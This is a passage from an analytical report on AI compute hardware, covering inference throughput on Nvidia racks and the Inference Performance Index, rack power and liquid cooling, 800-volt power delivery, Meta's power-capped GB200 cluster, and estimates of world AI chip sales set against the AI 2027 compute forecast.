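When a model reads a prompt, it processes thousands of tokens together, so it uses each weight thousands of times after fetching it from memory. When it writes an answer, it uses each weight only once per user before fetching it again for the next token.

A GB200 rack can do 720 petaFLOP/s at 4 bits, or 1,250 operations for every byte it reads from memory. Each byte holds two 4-bit weights, and each weight takes two operations per user, so about 310 users have to share each read to keep the arithmetic circuits busy, even before counting the time spent reading context.

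Mixture-of-experts models need many more users to keep the circuits busy. Their layers contain separate blocks of weights called experts, and a small part of the network, the router, picks a few of them for each token. This lets developers build a very large model without using all of its weights for every token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, according to the cloud company Hyperstack, so each expert handles one token in 56 on average. The model would therefore need 56 times as many users, or more than 17,000.

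Mixture-of-experts models gain from a larger domain mainly because its chips can share one copy of the experts. Nine eight-chip servers would each store and read all the experts. A 72-chip domain stores and reads them once for all its users, which leaves more memory for context and gives each expert more tokens to process.

In return, the chips have to communicate more. At each layer with experts, every token's numbers travel to the chips that hold its chosen experts, and the results travel back, so any chip may need to send data to any other. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) credits the performance of Nvidia's racks to the fast links between their chips. Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts*, which compares public benchmark results, finds that eight-chip servers from both Nvidia and AMD reach a performance limit when a large model like DeepSeek-R1 has to span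 more than one server.

### Real output and peak speed

Epoch AI fitted its model of inference to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia chips. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it includes the time chips spend sending data to each other. These losses cut the estimated output of a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

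From one generation to the next, real output can rise much more than peak speed. A B300 has 2.5 times the peak 8-bit speed of an H100. In tests by SemiAnalysis, the GB300 rack achieved up to 65 times the performance of H100s when both used 8 bits, and up to 100 times when the GB300 used 4 bits and the H100s still used 8.

The "up to" figure depends on how fast each user is served. An operator can serve many users slowly or a few users quickly. As the speed per user rises, the older hardware's total output eventually falls to almost nothing, so the ratio between the two systems rises sharply. In an extreme case from SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, at 107 tokens a second per user, a chip in a GB300 rack produces 169 times as many tokens as an H200. Kimi K3's weights take about 1.5 TB and eight H200s have only about 1.1 TB of memory, so the H200s probably had to share the model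 over the slower network.

Joining more chips doesn't always make a model run faster. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that a single B200 server with specially tuned software reached 500 tokens a second per user on GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters. That was about three times the speed of a GB300 rack with standard software. At 8 bits per parameter, GLM-5 fits in the memory of one B200 server, so holding it doesn't require the rack's extra chips.

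### The Inference Performance Index

The 4.6× figure mentioned earlier for growth in agentic inference capacity comes from the Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI published in November 2026. The Russian news article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) explains that the index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. Each request has 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new ones. The estimate therefore depends on memory size and bandwidth, the links between chips, and support for short number formats, as well as arithmetic speed.

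By this measure, a GB300 chip has eight times the capacity of an H200. The combined capacity of all AI chips ever sold grew 4.6 times in the year to the second quarter of 2026 (90% range 4.2 to 5.1), while their total 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips account for most of the difference. They made up 50% of the 8-bit compute but 73% of the agentic capacity, so each unit of Blackwell compute provided about 2.7 times as much agentic capacity as a unit of other chips' compute.

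The index is calculated from specifications and leaves out software quality. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, the GB300's real output was about half of what the index predicted. The 4.6× still holds if other chips fall short by the same proportion, but not if older chips fall short by more or less. The result also depends on the choice of task. In Epoch AI's earlier model, which used contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, the world's inference capacity grew 3.4× a year.

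Total agentic capacity probably won't keep growing at 4.6×. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. In Epoch AI's model, Vera Rubin has only about 2.2 times the agentic capacity of GB300 per chip, which is closer to the 2.8-fold rise in memory bandwidth than to the 3.5-fold rise in 8-bit speed. As Rubin replaces Blackwell, agentic capacity and 8-bit compute should grow at more similar rates.

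### Tests of Vera Rubin

The cloud company CoreWeave published early test results for Vera Rubin in July 2026. Ibarra and colleagues, who write for SemiAnalysis, compared these results with their own measurements of Blackwell but hadn't verified CoreWeave's numbers. CoreWeave used a pre-production rack with no connection to other racks. It ran DeepSeek R1, an older mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, on single requests with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out.

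The table shows how many times as many output tokens Vera Rubin produced per megawatt:

| Tokens per second per user | Against GB300, July 2026 software | Against GB200, 2025 software |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | about 2× | under 3× at low speeds |
| 150 | between 2× and 4× | about 10× |
| 200 | about 4× | about 6× |
| 300 | 5.4× | GB200 can't reach this speed |

The tenfold gain that Nvidia advertises appears in this test only at about 150 tokens a second, and only against GB200 software from 2025. The introduction to SemiAnalysis' article says that Vera Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much per megawatt as GB200, but the detailed comparison gives that figure for GB300 at 300 tokens a second, a speed at which GB300 can barely run the model.

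Rubin's advantage is smaller per dollar. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a Rubin chip costs $3.57 an hour to own and run, compared with $1.84 for a GB200 chip. At speeds of up to 100 tokens a second, tokens from a GB200 with current software cost about 1.5 times as much as Rubin's. The test may understate Rubin's advantage, since larger models and longer contexts should benefit more from its memory.

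Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* has since reported up to 30 times the output of GB300 per megawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro, using recordings of real coding sessions. Nvidia ran the test, and SemiAnalysis, which designed the workload, had not yet reviewed the result. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.2 times per chip is also for agents with long contexts, and the gain per megawatt would be lower because a Rubin chip draws more power. The 30× figure may well come from a speed at which GB300 is close to its limit, as the 5.4× figure did. Until someone outside Nvidia confirms the 30× figure, it is more sensible to expect two to four times the output per megawatt for most work.

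Vendors can choose which results to advertise, even from independent benchmarks. Artificial Analysis runs one that measures how many coding agents a system can support per megawatt while meeting set targets for speed and delay. Nvidia advertises a gain of up to 20 times from H200 to GB300 on this benchmark, for one model at one of several target levels. Epoch AI's index puts the gain at eight times per chip, or about four times per watt, since a GB300 chip draws about twice the power of an H200.

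Training gains less than inference from the new racks. It processes many tokens at once, as a model does when reading a prompt, so arithmetic speed usually matters more than memory bandwidth. This is why Nvidia's projection for Vera Rubin, that training will need a quarter as many chips, roughly matches the rise in peak speed. For a developer that uses most of its chips for training, H100-equivalents are therefore still a better guide to growth than the new index.

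## What power and cooling does a dense rack need, and what does a site gain?

An ordinary server rack draws 5 to 15 kilowatts, while a Vera Rubin rack draws up to 240. Dense racks therefore need heavier wiring and, because nearly all of that power becomes heat, better cooling. Packing chips closely doesn't increase the site's electricity supply, so a site with a fixed supply gains computing power only when new chips do more work per kilowatt.

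### How much power one rack draws

The first racks of AI servers needed moderately more power than the racks data centres already had. *1,000 homes of power in a filing cabinet* (Long, 2025), a Goldman Sachs article, puts a rack of eight-chip servers at 20 to 40 kilowatts, which operators could still manage in existing buildings. *AI super-densification* (Bizo, 2025), an Uptime Institute analysis, gives 40 kilowatts for the H100 racks of 2023 and 2024. Power rose much more with the 72-chip racks, which *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (Zahner, Habibi and Ferdowsi, 2026) places in the 120-kilowatt class.

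Server makers publish higher figures for Vera Rubin than the 180 kilowatts in the earlier table of racks. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack, and Gigabyte's specification for the NVIDIA rack lists up to 240. These figures are probably upper limits, which engineers need to choose cables and pipes. Operators can run the chips below those limits.

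| Rack | Power (kW) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers | 5–15 | Long |
| Eight-chip H100 servers | about 40 | Bizo |
| GB200 and GB300 NVL72 | about 120 | Zahner and colleagues |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 227–240 | Supermicro, Gigabyte on the NVIDIA rack |
| Kyber, 2025 plan | 600 | Long |

The last row is the least certain. Zahner and colleagues give a target of more than a megawatt for Kyber, but the reported loss of the four-die chip suggests a lower figure. A Kyber rack with 144 of today's Rubin chips would draw roughly as much as two Vera Rubin racks, or up to 480 kilowatts.

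### Why air cooling gives out

Fans cool a rack by blowing room air through it. A cubic metre of air absorbs about 1.2 kilojoules of heat for each degree Celsius it warms. If the air warms by 15 degrees, a 40-kilowatt rack needs 2.2 cubic metres of air every second, and a 120-kilowatt rack needs 6.6. The front of a rack measures roughly 1.2 square metres, so air moves through the 120-kilowatt rack at about 20 kilometres an hour on average, and much faster in the gaps between components.

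Fan power rises with roughly the cube of the airflow, so tripling the airflow takes about 27 times the power. This makes air cooling impractical beyond some tens of kilowatts per rack, though there is no exact limit. Thin, tightly stacked servers also leave little room for the tall metal fins that pass a chip's heat to the air, and the chips themselves run hotter. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki, 2026) lists AI chips rated at up to 1,600 watts.

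Water carries about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for the same rise in temperature. Two litres of water a second are enough to cool a 120-kilowatt rack.

In direct-to-chip cooling, a metal block with fine channels inside, called a cold plate, sits on each chip. A pump pushes coolant through the channels, where it picks up the chip's heat. The coolant then flows through pipes to a coolant distribution unit, where it passes the heat to the building's water loop, and cooling towers or radiators release the heat outside. Keeping the two loops separate protects the fine channels from dirt in the building's water.

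Vera Rubin takes cooling water at 45°C, according to Nvidia, and even the copper bar that distributes power inside the rack is liquid-cooled. Outdoor air is cooler than 45°C almost everywhere, so a site can often do without chillers, the refrigeration machines that cool water below the outdoor temperature. The electricity that chillers would have used can then go to computing.

### What an older building must change

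Older buildings usually have no water loop for servers, so their owners have to add pipes, coolant distribution units and leak detectors. Long expected Kyber to end such conversions. According to Bizo, one-megawatt racks would need a coolant distribution unit for every one or two racks, a separate cabinet for the power supply, and more medium-voltage cabling within the site.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta installed liquid-cooled GB200 racks in five of its traditional air-cooled buildings, which have no chilled water for servers. Next to each compute rack, Meta placed two cabinets that transfer heat from the warm coolant to the room's air. These cabinets use only about 3% as much power as the servers.

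Meta also split each group of 72 chips across two compute racks joined by cables. It did this mainly because it wanted twice the usual network bandwidth per chip, which required twice as many conventional processors and therefore more space. Including the four cooling cabinets, each group filled six cabinets, or 12 chips per cabinet, compared with 16 in Meta's plan for H100 racks. The new chips therefore took up more cabinet space per chip than the H100s, although all 72 still worked as a single domain.

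### From 48 volts to 800

Power supplies inside today's racks convert the building's alternating current (AC) into direct current (DC) at 48 to 54 volts. Thick copper bars then carry it to the servers. The current in the bars follows from a simple formula:

current in amperes = power in watts / voltage

| Rack power | Current at 48 V | Current at 800 V |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kW | 2,500 A | 150 A |
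| 240 kW | 5,000 A | 300 A |
| 600 kW | 12,500 A | 750 A |

The power lost as heat in a conductor equals the square of the current times the resistance. Raising a rack's power from 120 to 600 kilowatts at 48 volts multiplies the current by 5 and the loss in the same conductors by 25. Engineers would need conductors five times as thick to keep the loss at the same share of the rack's power. At 800 volts, the current for the same power is about 17 times smaller, and the loss in the same conductors falls by a factor of nearly 280. Engineers use much of this gain to make the conductors thinner.

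Nvidia calculated in 2025 that a one-megawatt rack at 54 volts would need up to 200 kilograms of copper bars. Space is an even tighter limit. Today's racks hold up to eight shelves of power supplies, and the same design at Kyber's power would need about 64 rack units of height (one unit is 4.4 centimetres). SemiAnalysis notes that this would fill an entire rack and leave no room for chips. An 800-volt supply lets operators move the conversion from AC to DC out of the compute rack.

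In its 2025 article, Nvidia expected problems with 54-volt power to start at 200 kilowatts per rack and planned full production of 800-volt data centres for 2027. The company has since found ways to use the lower voltage for longer. *800 VDC Architecture*, a 2026 Nvidia white paper by Huntington and Tu, describes 54-volt systems with liquid-cooled power shelves that can supply 330 kilowatts in the Vera Rubin generation and 570 kilowatts in the next. The larger system would carry about 10,600 amperes. Racks that distribute 800 volts internally come only after that next generation, so doubling Vera Rubin's power doesn't strictly depend on them.

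The white paper also sets out three ways to bring 800 volts to a rack:

| Equipment | Capacity | Planned for |
|---|---|---|
| Power cabinet beside the compute racks | 660 kW | production in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Power centre for a row of racks | up to 2 MW | third quarter of 2027 at the earliest |
| Power block for a whole hall | about 4.8 MW | – |

The first option suits older buildings because it takes in ordinary AC and can feed two compute racks. According to NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture*, it requires no change to the building's electrical system. Huntington and Tu are more cautious, noting that the power cabinet takes up floor space and needs 12 to 24 heavy power cables, and that operators may have to check whether the row has enough AC capacity. Long's forecast that Kyber would end retrofitting may still be right about cooling,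 but the power cabinet weakens his argument about electricity.

Direct current creates a safety problem because an electric arc at a loose connector can keep burning. Alternating current drops to zero twice in every cycle, which helps to extinguish an arc, but direct current does not. Nvidia's design cuts the power before anyone can unlock a connector.

### Efficiency gains and swinging loads

Electricity passes through several conversions between the grid and the chip, which runs at less than one volt. Each conversion typically loses 1 to 3% of the power, according to McKinsey. Converting grid power to 800 volts DC at the edge of the site removes some of these steps, and Nvidia claims this improves overall efficiency by up to 5%. Zahner and colleagues repeat the figure from earlier publications and did not test it.

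They report a further gain of about 1% from a converter beside the chip that goes from 800 volts to 12.5 in a single step and takes up 26% less area than a design with several steps. Nvidia's other headline numbers, 85% more power through the same conductor and 45% less copper than 415-volt AC, describe the same gain, since carrying 1.85 times the power through the same copper means the same power needs only about 54% as much copper.

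For a site with a fixed electricity supply, the move to 800 volts therefore adds at most about 5% to its computing power. The main use of the higher voltage is to make very dense racks possible.

AI work can lose some of that gain again. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then wait for data at the same time, so their power use swings up and down together. Power converters are least efficient at low load. Joshi, Alenezi and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency*, calculated the cost for a load that spends half of each second at 5,000 watts and the other half at 510:

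| Load at the chip | Efficiency from rack input to chip |
|---|---|
| 5,000 W | 90.35% |
| 510 W | 81.55% |
| Swinging between the two | 89.45% |
| Constant 2,755 W, the same average | 90.96% |

For the same electricity, the computing hardware receives 1.66% less power under the swinging load than under the constant one. This figure was calculated from manufacturers' efficiency curves, not measured on a running rack, and a tenfold swing every second is a severe case. But the calculation leaves out the transformer and the backup power system, where Joshi and colleagues expect further losses.

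Nvidia acknowledges that higher voltage does not reduce the swings in power draw. The usual remedy is to store energy near the chips and release it during peaks. Nvidia fits Vera Rubin racks with 20 times more storage than before. In the new power cabinets, each 18.3-kilowatt supply unit stores 1,200 joules, enough to carry its full load for about 0.07 seconds. That can smooth brief spikes but not a half-second pause in a training run.

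Meta instead used a small program that gives its chips meaningless arithmetic to do when they would otherwise sit idle for a moment. This arithmetic can draw nearly 800 watts per chip. Ardestani and colleagues report that the method removed the power pulses from training and slowed the real work by less than 3%. It protects the electrical equipment and the grid but wastes electricity.

### Two factors in compute per rack

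The computing power of a rack is the product of two factors:

compute per rack = compute per kilowatt × kilowatts per rack

If a site's power is fixed, it can run only half as many racks when each draws twice as much. Raising the power per rack therefore doesn't increase the site's total compute, but raising the compute per kilowatt does. The table below splits the growth in 8-bit peak speed across Nvidia's racks into these two factors, using 240 kilowatts for Vera Rubin.

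| Step | Compute per rack | Kilowatts per rack | Compute per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to GB200 | 5.7× | 2.9× | 2.0× |
| GB200 to GB300 | 1× | 1.2× | 0.9× |
| GB300 to Vera Rubin | 3.5× | 1.7× | 2.0× |
| H100 to Vera Rubin | 20× | 5.9× | 3.4× |

A site that replaced all its H100 racks with Vera Rubin would get about 3.4 times the peak computing power, although each new rack is 20 times as fast. If each Vera Rubin rack drew 180 kilowatts, the site would get 4.6 times as much. GB300 was slightly worse than GB200 by this measure, because Nvidia raised its power draw but made it faster only at 4-bit precision.

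### Meta's 150-megawatt cluster

Ardestani and colleagues give the best public account of this trade-off at a real site. Six to 12 months before GB200 chips were generally available, Meta had to decide how many to install at a site with 150 megawatts of power.

The GB200 accepts power limits of up to 1,200 watts per chip. A lower limit slows each chip but leaves power for more of them. Meta's engineers looked for the limit that gave the highest total:

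site output = number of chips × output per chip

number of chips = site power / power per chip

The power per chip includes its share of the conventional processors, fans and network. Simulations of large training runs gave these results, relative to the full 1,200 watts:

| Limit per chip | Output per chip | Site output |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 W | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 W | 95% | 109% |
| 900 W | 88% | 106% |

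Cutting the first 200 watts from a chip's power limit slows it only slightly, because parts of the work don't depend on the limit. Memory bandwidth stays the same down to 1,000 watts, though it is 15% lower at 800, and more power doesn't speed up a chip that is waiting for data. Below 1,000 watts, each watt saved reduces performance more. Each added chip also needs network and server equipment, which draws power too, so cutting chip power by 25% makes room for only about 20% more chips.

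Meta chose 960 watts for its plan and compared it with an H100 cluster on the same site:

| | H100 at 700 W | GB200 at 960 W | GB200 at 1,200 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per rack | 16 | 36 | 36 |
| Power budget per rack (kW) | 17.7 | 49.6 | 56.2 |
| Chips on the site | 108,000 | 86,000 | 74,000 |
| Output per chip | 1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Output of the site | 1 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

Each GB200 chip does 2.4 times the work of an H100, but a site can power a fifth fewer of them, so its total output is only 1.9 times as high. A GB200 rack holds 2.25 times as many chips as an H100 rack and does 5.4 times the work. It also needs 2.8 times the power, so its output per unit of power is 1.9 times as high, which matches the gain for the whole site.

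These are planning figures based on simulated performance. The GB200 plan also allowed 8% more power for computing equipment than Meta's usual limit, while the H100 plan did not, so better chips may not account for the whole gain. Meta eventually installed about 83,000 chips because of other constraints, such as the number of ports on its network switches.

After installation, the engineers found more power to use. The racks' own sensors overstated consumption, and tests with a sample model showed that Meta could safely raise the limit to 1,020 watts, which improved performance by 2 to 3%. Meta had also spread its equipment unevenly across the electrical system, which left 5 to 10% of the site's power unused. More than half of the main switchboards had at least 160 kilowatts to spare, while 13% had less than 50.

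Moving the racks would have meant re-laying optical fibre, so Meta wrote a program, Dimmer, to control their power. When a switchboard or panel comes within 3% of its limit, Dimmer slightly lowers the power of the chips connected to that equipment. It spreads the cut widely because one badly slowed chip would hold up all the others in a training run. With Dimmer as a safeguard, Meta could use more of the spare power and gained about another 2%. Together, the lower initial limit and the two later adjustments raised site output by about 14% compared with running every chip at 1,200 watts.

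Nvidia advertises a larger gain from similar software. In its example, a fixed power allowance for each rack leaves 170 of a site's 540 kilowatts unused, and adjusting power between racks makes room for one more rack. Much of that gain depends on how cautious the operator was before. A Meta rack would draw 72 kilowatts if every part ran at its limit at once, but Meta budgeted less than 50 from the start. An operator that plans as tightly as Meta should therefore expect a much smaller gain than the one in Nvidia's example.

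### When density is worth its cost

Density can still improve the first factor indirectly. Ardestani and colleagues attribute GB200's doubled performance per watt partly to its larger scale-up domain, since chips with fast links spend less time waiting. Huntington and Tu make the same argument for denser racks in general. But a domain can span more than one cabinet, as it does in Meta's pair of cabled racks.

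Bizo doubts that this benefit justifies one-megawatt racks for most buyers. He thinks tight coupling brings gains well above 10% only in systems with many thousands of chips, and that smaller systems gain too little to pay for the special power and cooling equipment. Long, by contrast, estimates that the chips could cost more than twice as much as the building, even if the data centre housed only one generation of servers before demolition. A moderate improvement in how well the chips are used can therefore pay for expensive infrastructure.

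Both arguments can hold, for different customers. A company like Meta, with 83,000 chips on one site, can recover the cost of denser racks from a small gain per chip. A firm with a few dozen servers has too few chips to recover that cost, and may do better with less dense racks in its existing building.

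## How fast is world supply growing, and does the rack outgrow it?

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6× in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Over most periods, the 8-bit computing power of Nvidia's newest rack has grown more slowly than that. The clear exception was 2025, when Nvidia's customers moved from eight-chip servers to 72-chip racks. Computing power per rack rose so fast that year that Nvidia probably sold only about half as many racks as a year earlier.

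### From revenue to a chip count

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute turns a company's revenue into a count of chips. For Nvidia, it starts from the revenue from AI computing hardware. It splits this among chip models according to what executives told investors about the product mix, then divides each part by an estimated price:

chips sold = compute revenue × model's share of revenue / average price per chip

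In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned $11 billion from Blackwell, then its newest generation. Epoch AI puts the price of a Blackwell B200 at $33,000 to $42,000. At $37,000 each, Nvidia would have sold about 297,000 of them, equal in computing power to about 750,000 H100s. Two of the quarter's three months fell in 2024, so about two-thirds of the chips, or 198,000, count toward the last calendar quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's January 2026 table lists 201,000 for that quarter.

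Price is a weak point because Nvidia sells chips in several forms. A whole GB200 rack cost $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per chip. But that price includes networking equipment, which Nvidia reports separately, and other companies assemble many of the racks and supply some of the parts. Epoch AI therefore uses a lower price per chip.

The product mix matters too, because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. A billion dollars buys 40,000 H100s at $25,000 each, or 27,000 B200s at $37,000 each, which have the computing power of 68,000 H100s. An analyst who mistakenly assigns B200 revenue to the H100 would undercount the computing power sold by about 40%.

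Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, disclosed shipment figures that outsiders can use to check the method. By October 2025, Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwell chips, excluding China. Huang gave the Blackwell figure as 6 million because he was counting dies, two per chip. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells, so its Hopper count was slightly too high and its Blackwell count about 15% too low. In H100-equivalents the two errors partly cancel, and the model's total of 10.7 million is about 7% below the 11.6 million implied by Huang's numbers.

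There is less evidence for other companies. Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which handles the chips' physical design and orders production from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Epoch AI uses Broadcom's statements and press reports to estimate Google's total payments, then divides that total by a chip price calculated from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. It relies mainly on one disclosure of Trainium2 volumes for Amazon and on analysts' estimates for Huawei.

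Later evidence can change these numbers a lot. Epoch AI's January table gave Amazon 388,000 H100-equivalents for the last quarter of 2025. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of chip sales in the same unit, gives 221,000. The difference is large for Amazon but less than 4% of that quarter's world total.

A percentage error that stays the same from year to year doesn't affect the growth rate, so a model that always counts 15% too few chips still gives the right rate. The growth estimate is most at risk when a new generation of chips arrives, because analysts then know least about its price and its share of sales.

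### Growth since 2022

Epoch AI's data on AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin in 2024, so a fair comparison with earlier years can include only Nvidia and Google. The figures below are millions of H100-equivalents sold in the last quarter of each year. The 2025 figures come from Voronoi.

| Last quarter of | Nvidia and Google | Growth in a year | Five makers | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.09 | | – | |
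| 2023 | 0.53 | 5.9× | – | |
| 2024 | 1.52 | 2.9× | 1.90 | |
| 2025 | 3.94 | 2.6× | 4.52 | 2.4× |

Nvidia's new H100 accounted for most of the jump in 2023. The table slightly overstates that jump because the 2022 figure leaves out a month of Google's purchases.

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that sales had grown 3.3× a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. In October it put the rate since 2024 at 2.5×. The two estimates don't conflict, because the earlier one fits a constant growth rate to both the boom and the slower years after it, while the later one excludes the boom. Fitting a constant rate to the eight quarters of 2024 and 2025 gives 2.6×, so the October figure doesn't depend much on the newest data.

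The world totals also need to be compared with care. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January, Epoch AI counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents sold, while the later count for the end of 2025 is about 20 million. Part of the difference comes from missing data, since the January table covered Nvidia's sales only up to 26 October.

Growth clearly slowed after 2023, as shown by both the like-for-like counts and Nvidia's reported revenue, which doesn't depend on price estimates. Nvidia's compute revenue rose 3.4× in the fiscal year to January 2024 and 2.6× in the year after.

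Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change isn't statistically significant. It may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

A rough calculation also suggests a slowdown. Sales in the January table add up to 12.7 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025, and Epoch AI found that the total grew 2.6× in the following year, which gives about 33 million by mid-2026. Subtracting the 21 million sold by the end of 2025 leaves about 12 million for the first half of 2026, roughly twice the 5.8 million sold in the first half of 2025. The calculation mixes two editions of the database, and rounding alone could put the result anywhere from 1.9× to 2.2×, so a slowdown is plausible but not established.

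Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, and their computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The computing power Google bought per quarter had hardly grown in the previous half-year, from 0.98 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 1 million in the second quarter. Compared with the third quarter of 2025, it grew 2.5×, the same as the world trend.

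Broadcom's AI chip revenue is also growing rapidly. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026) reports $16.7 billion in the company's third fiscal quarter, 3.2 times as much as a year earlier, and a forecast of $21.7 billion for the next quarter. Those sums include networking and chips for other customers, so they can't be converted directly into TPUs.

In November, Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to late October. That revenue averaged $43.8 billion a quarter from February to October 2025, so it has been roughly doubling each year since.

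Computing power probably grew faster than revenue. Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as GB200 in 8-bit calculations. If the price per chip rose 1.9×, in line with SemiAnalysis' estimate for the cost of owning and running one, Rubin provides about 1.8 times as much computing power per dollar. Vera Rubin's sales of nearly $20 billion would then make the quarter's total computing power about 15% higher than if all sales had been Blackwell. That effect will grow as Rubin's share of sales rises, which fits the idea of a temporary lull.

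### More chips and better chips

The next table splits the growth in new capacity into the number of chips sold and their average speed, using the chip counts in Epoch AI's January table.

| Periods compared | Makers | Computing power | Number of chips | Speed per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2022 and of 2023 | Nvidia, Google | 5.9× | 3.1× | 1.9× |
| 2023 and 2024 | Nvidia, Google | 3.1× | 2.6× | 1.2× |
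| January–September 2024 and 2025 | Nvidia, Google | 3.1× | 1.3× | 2.4× |
| January–September 2024 and 2025 | All five | 2.8× | 1.3× | 2.2× |

In 2024 supply grew mainly because factories made more chips. In 2025 it grew about as fast, but mostly because the average chip was faster. Nvidia was replacing the H100 with Blackwell, and Google was replacing its TPU v5e, which has a fifth of an H100's computing power, with the v6e, which has more than nine tenths. Nvidia also stopped selling the H20, a chip it had slowed down to comply with American export rules for China. Epoch AI counts an H20 as 0.15 of an H100, so removing it raises the average even if no other chip improves.

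But "better chips" can simply mean more silicon, such as Blackwell's second die. From the first nine months of 2024 to the same months of 2025, Nvidia's growth splits as follows:

2.9× computing power = 1.25× chips × 1.6× dies per chip × 1.4× speed per die

Nvidia sold a quarter more chips but twice as many dies, so its suppliers had to expand much faster than its chip sales grew.

Google's year to the third quarter of 2026 looks similar. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, barely more than the 781,000 a year earlier, but the average TPU was equivalent to 2.5 H100s, up from one. A TPU v7 is equivalent to only 2.3, so the shipments must have included something faster. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of the next version, the 8i, in its third fiscal quarter. Broadcom's chief executive claimed that the 8i at least matches Vera Rubin, though he was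 promoting his company's product.

### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean (2025) used the same split to predict supply in *Compute Forecast*, written for AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025. He predicted that the world's total AI computing power would grow 2.25× a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

Dean's two factors are efficiency and production. Efficiency is the computing power of a given area of silicon, which he expected to rise 1.35× a year, in line with its past trend. Production is the total area of silicon in AI chips, measured in H100-sized pieces, so a B200 counts as about two. He thought suppliers would roughly double their packaging and memory capacity each year, and he divided that growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. This gave production growth of about 1.65× a year.

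The table compares his forecast with the counts, in millions of H100-equivalents. He measured chips by their speed times the bit length of the numbers they process, which gives nearly the same ratios between most chips as 8-bit speed does.

| | Forecast of April 2025 | Counted since |
|---|---|---|
| Made or sold in 2024 | 5 | 5.3 |
| Made or sold in 2025 | 11 | 14 |
| Total, end of 2024 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
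| Total, end of 2025 | 18 | 20–21 |
| Total, mid-2026 | – | about 33 |
| Total, end of 2026 | 40 | – |
| Total, end of 2027 | 100 | – |

Dean started from a larger total than the later count supports, but he expected slower growth. His total roughly doubles in 2025, whereas Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that it tripled. By the end of that year, the total was more than a tenth above his forecast, and new chips had added about 30% more computing power than he expected.

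For Nvidia, which sells about two thirds of the world's supply, the forecast fell short in 2025 mainly because it underestimated growth in the number of dies produced. That number doubled, compared with a predicted 1.65×. The speed of the average die rose 1.4×, close to the predicted 1.35×.

Efficiency may later exceed Dean's forecast, depending on the number format. He expected a Rubin chip to be six times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits. It is only four times as fast at 16 bits, but almost nine times as fast at 8 bits, or about 4.4 times as fast per die. Dean assumed an average of 2.4 per die for the chips made in 2027. Many chips sold that year won't be Rubins, so the real average should be well below 4.4, but his figure now looks low.

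The total needs to grow about 2.1× a year from 33 million in mid-2026 to reach the forecast 100 million by the end of 2027. At the recent rate of 2.6× a year, it would get there around late August 2027, so the forecast looks slightly cautious.

Dean expected production growth to fall from 1.65× to about 1.25× a year after 2027, because AI chips would by then use a large share of TSMC's most advanced wafers. With efficiency still rising 1.35× a year, the computing power of new chips would grow only about 1.7× a year. There is no data yet to test this part of the forecast.

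### How many racks Nvidia sells

The number of racks sold shows whether the average rack is outgrowing supply:

racks sold = new capacity / compute per rack

racks sold = (chips sold × speed per chip) / (chips per rack × speed per chip)

racks sold = chips sold / chips per rack

Chip speed and number format cancel out, so the average rack's computing power outgrows world supply if and only if the number of chips per rack grows faster than the number of chips sold.

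The table applies this to Nvidia's third-quarter sales each year, assuming 32 chips per rack for all older models and 72 for Blackwell. The Blackwell figure is reasonable because Epoch AI found that customers bought most Blackwell chips in 72-chip racks. The figure for older models is rougher, since Meta, for instance, planned for only 16 H100s per rack.

| Third quarter of | Chips sold | Racks | H100-equivalents sold | H100-equivalents per rack |
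|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 400,000 | 12,500 | 343,000 | 27 |
| 2024 | 1,066,000 | 33,300 | 832,000 | 25 |
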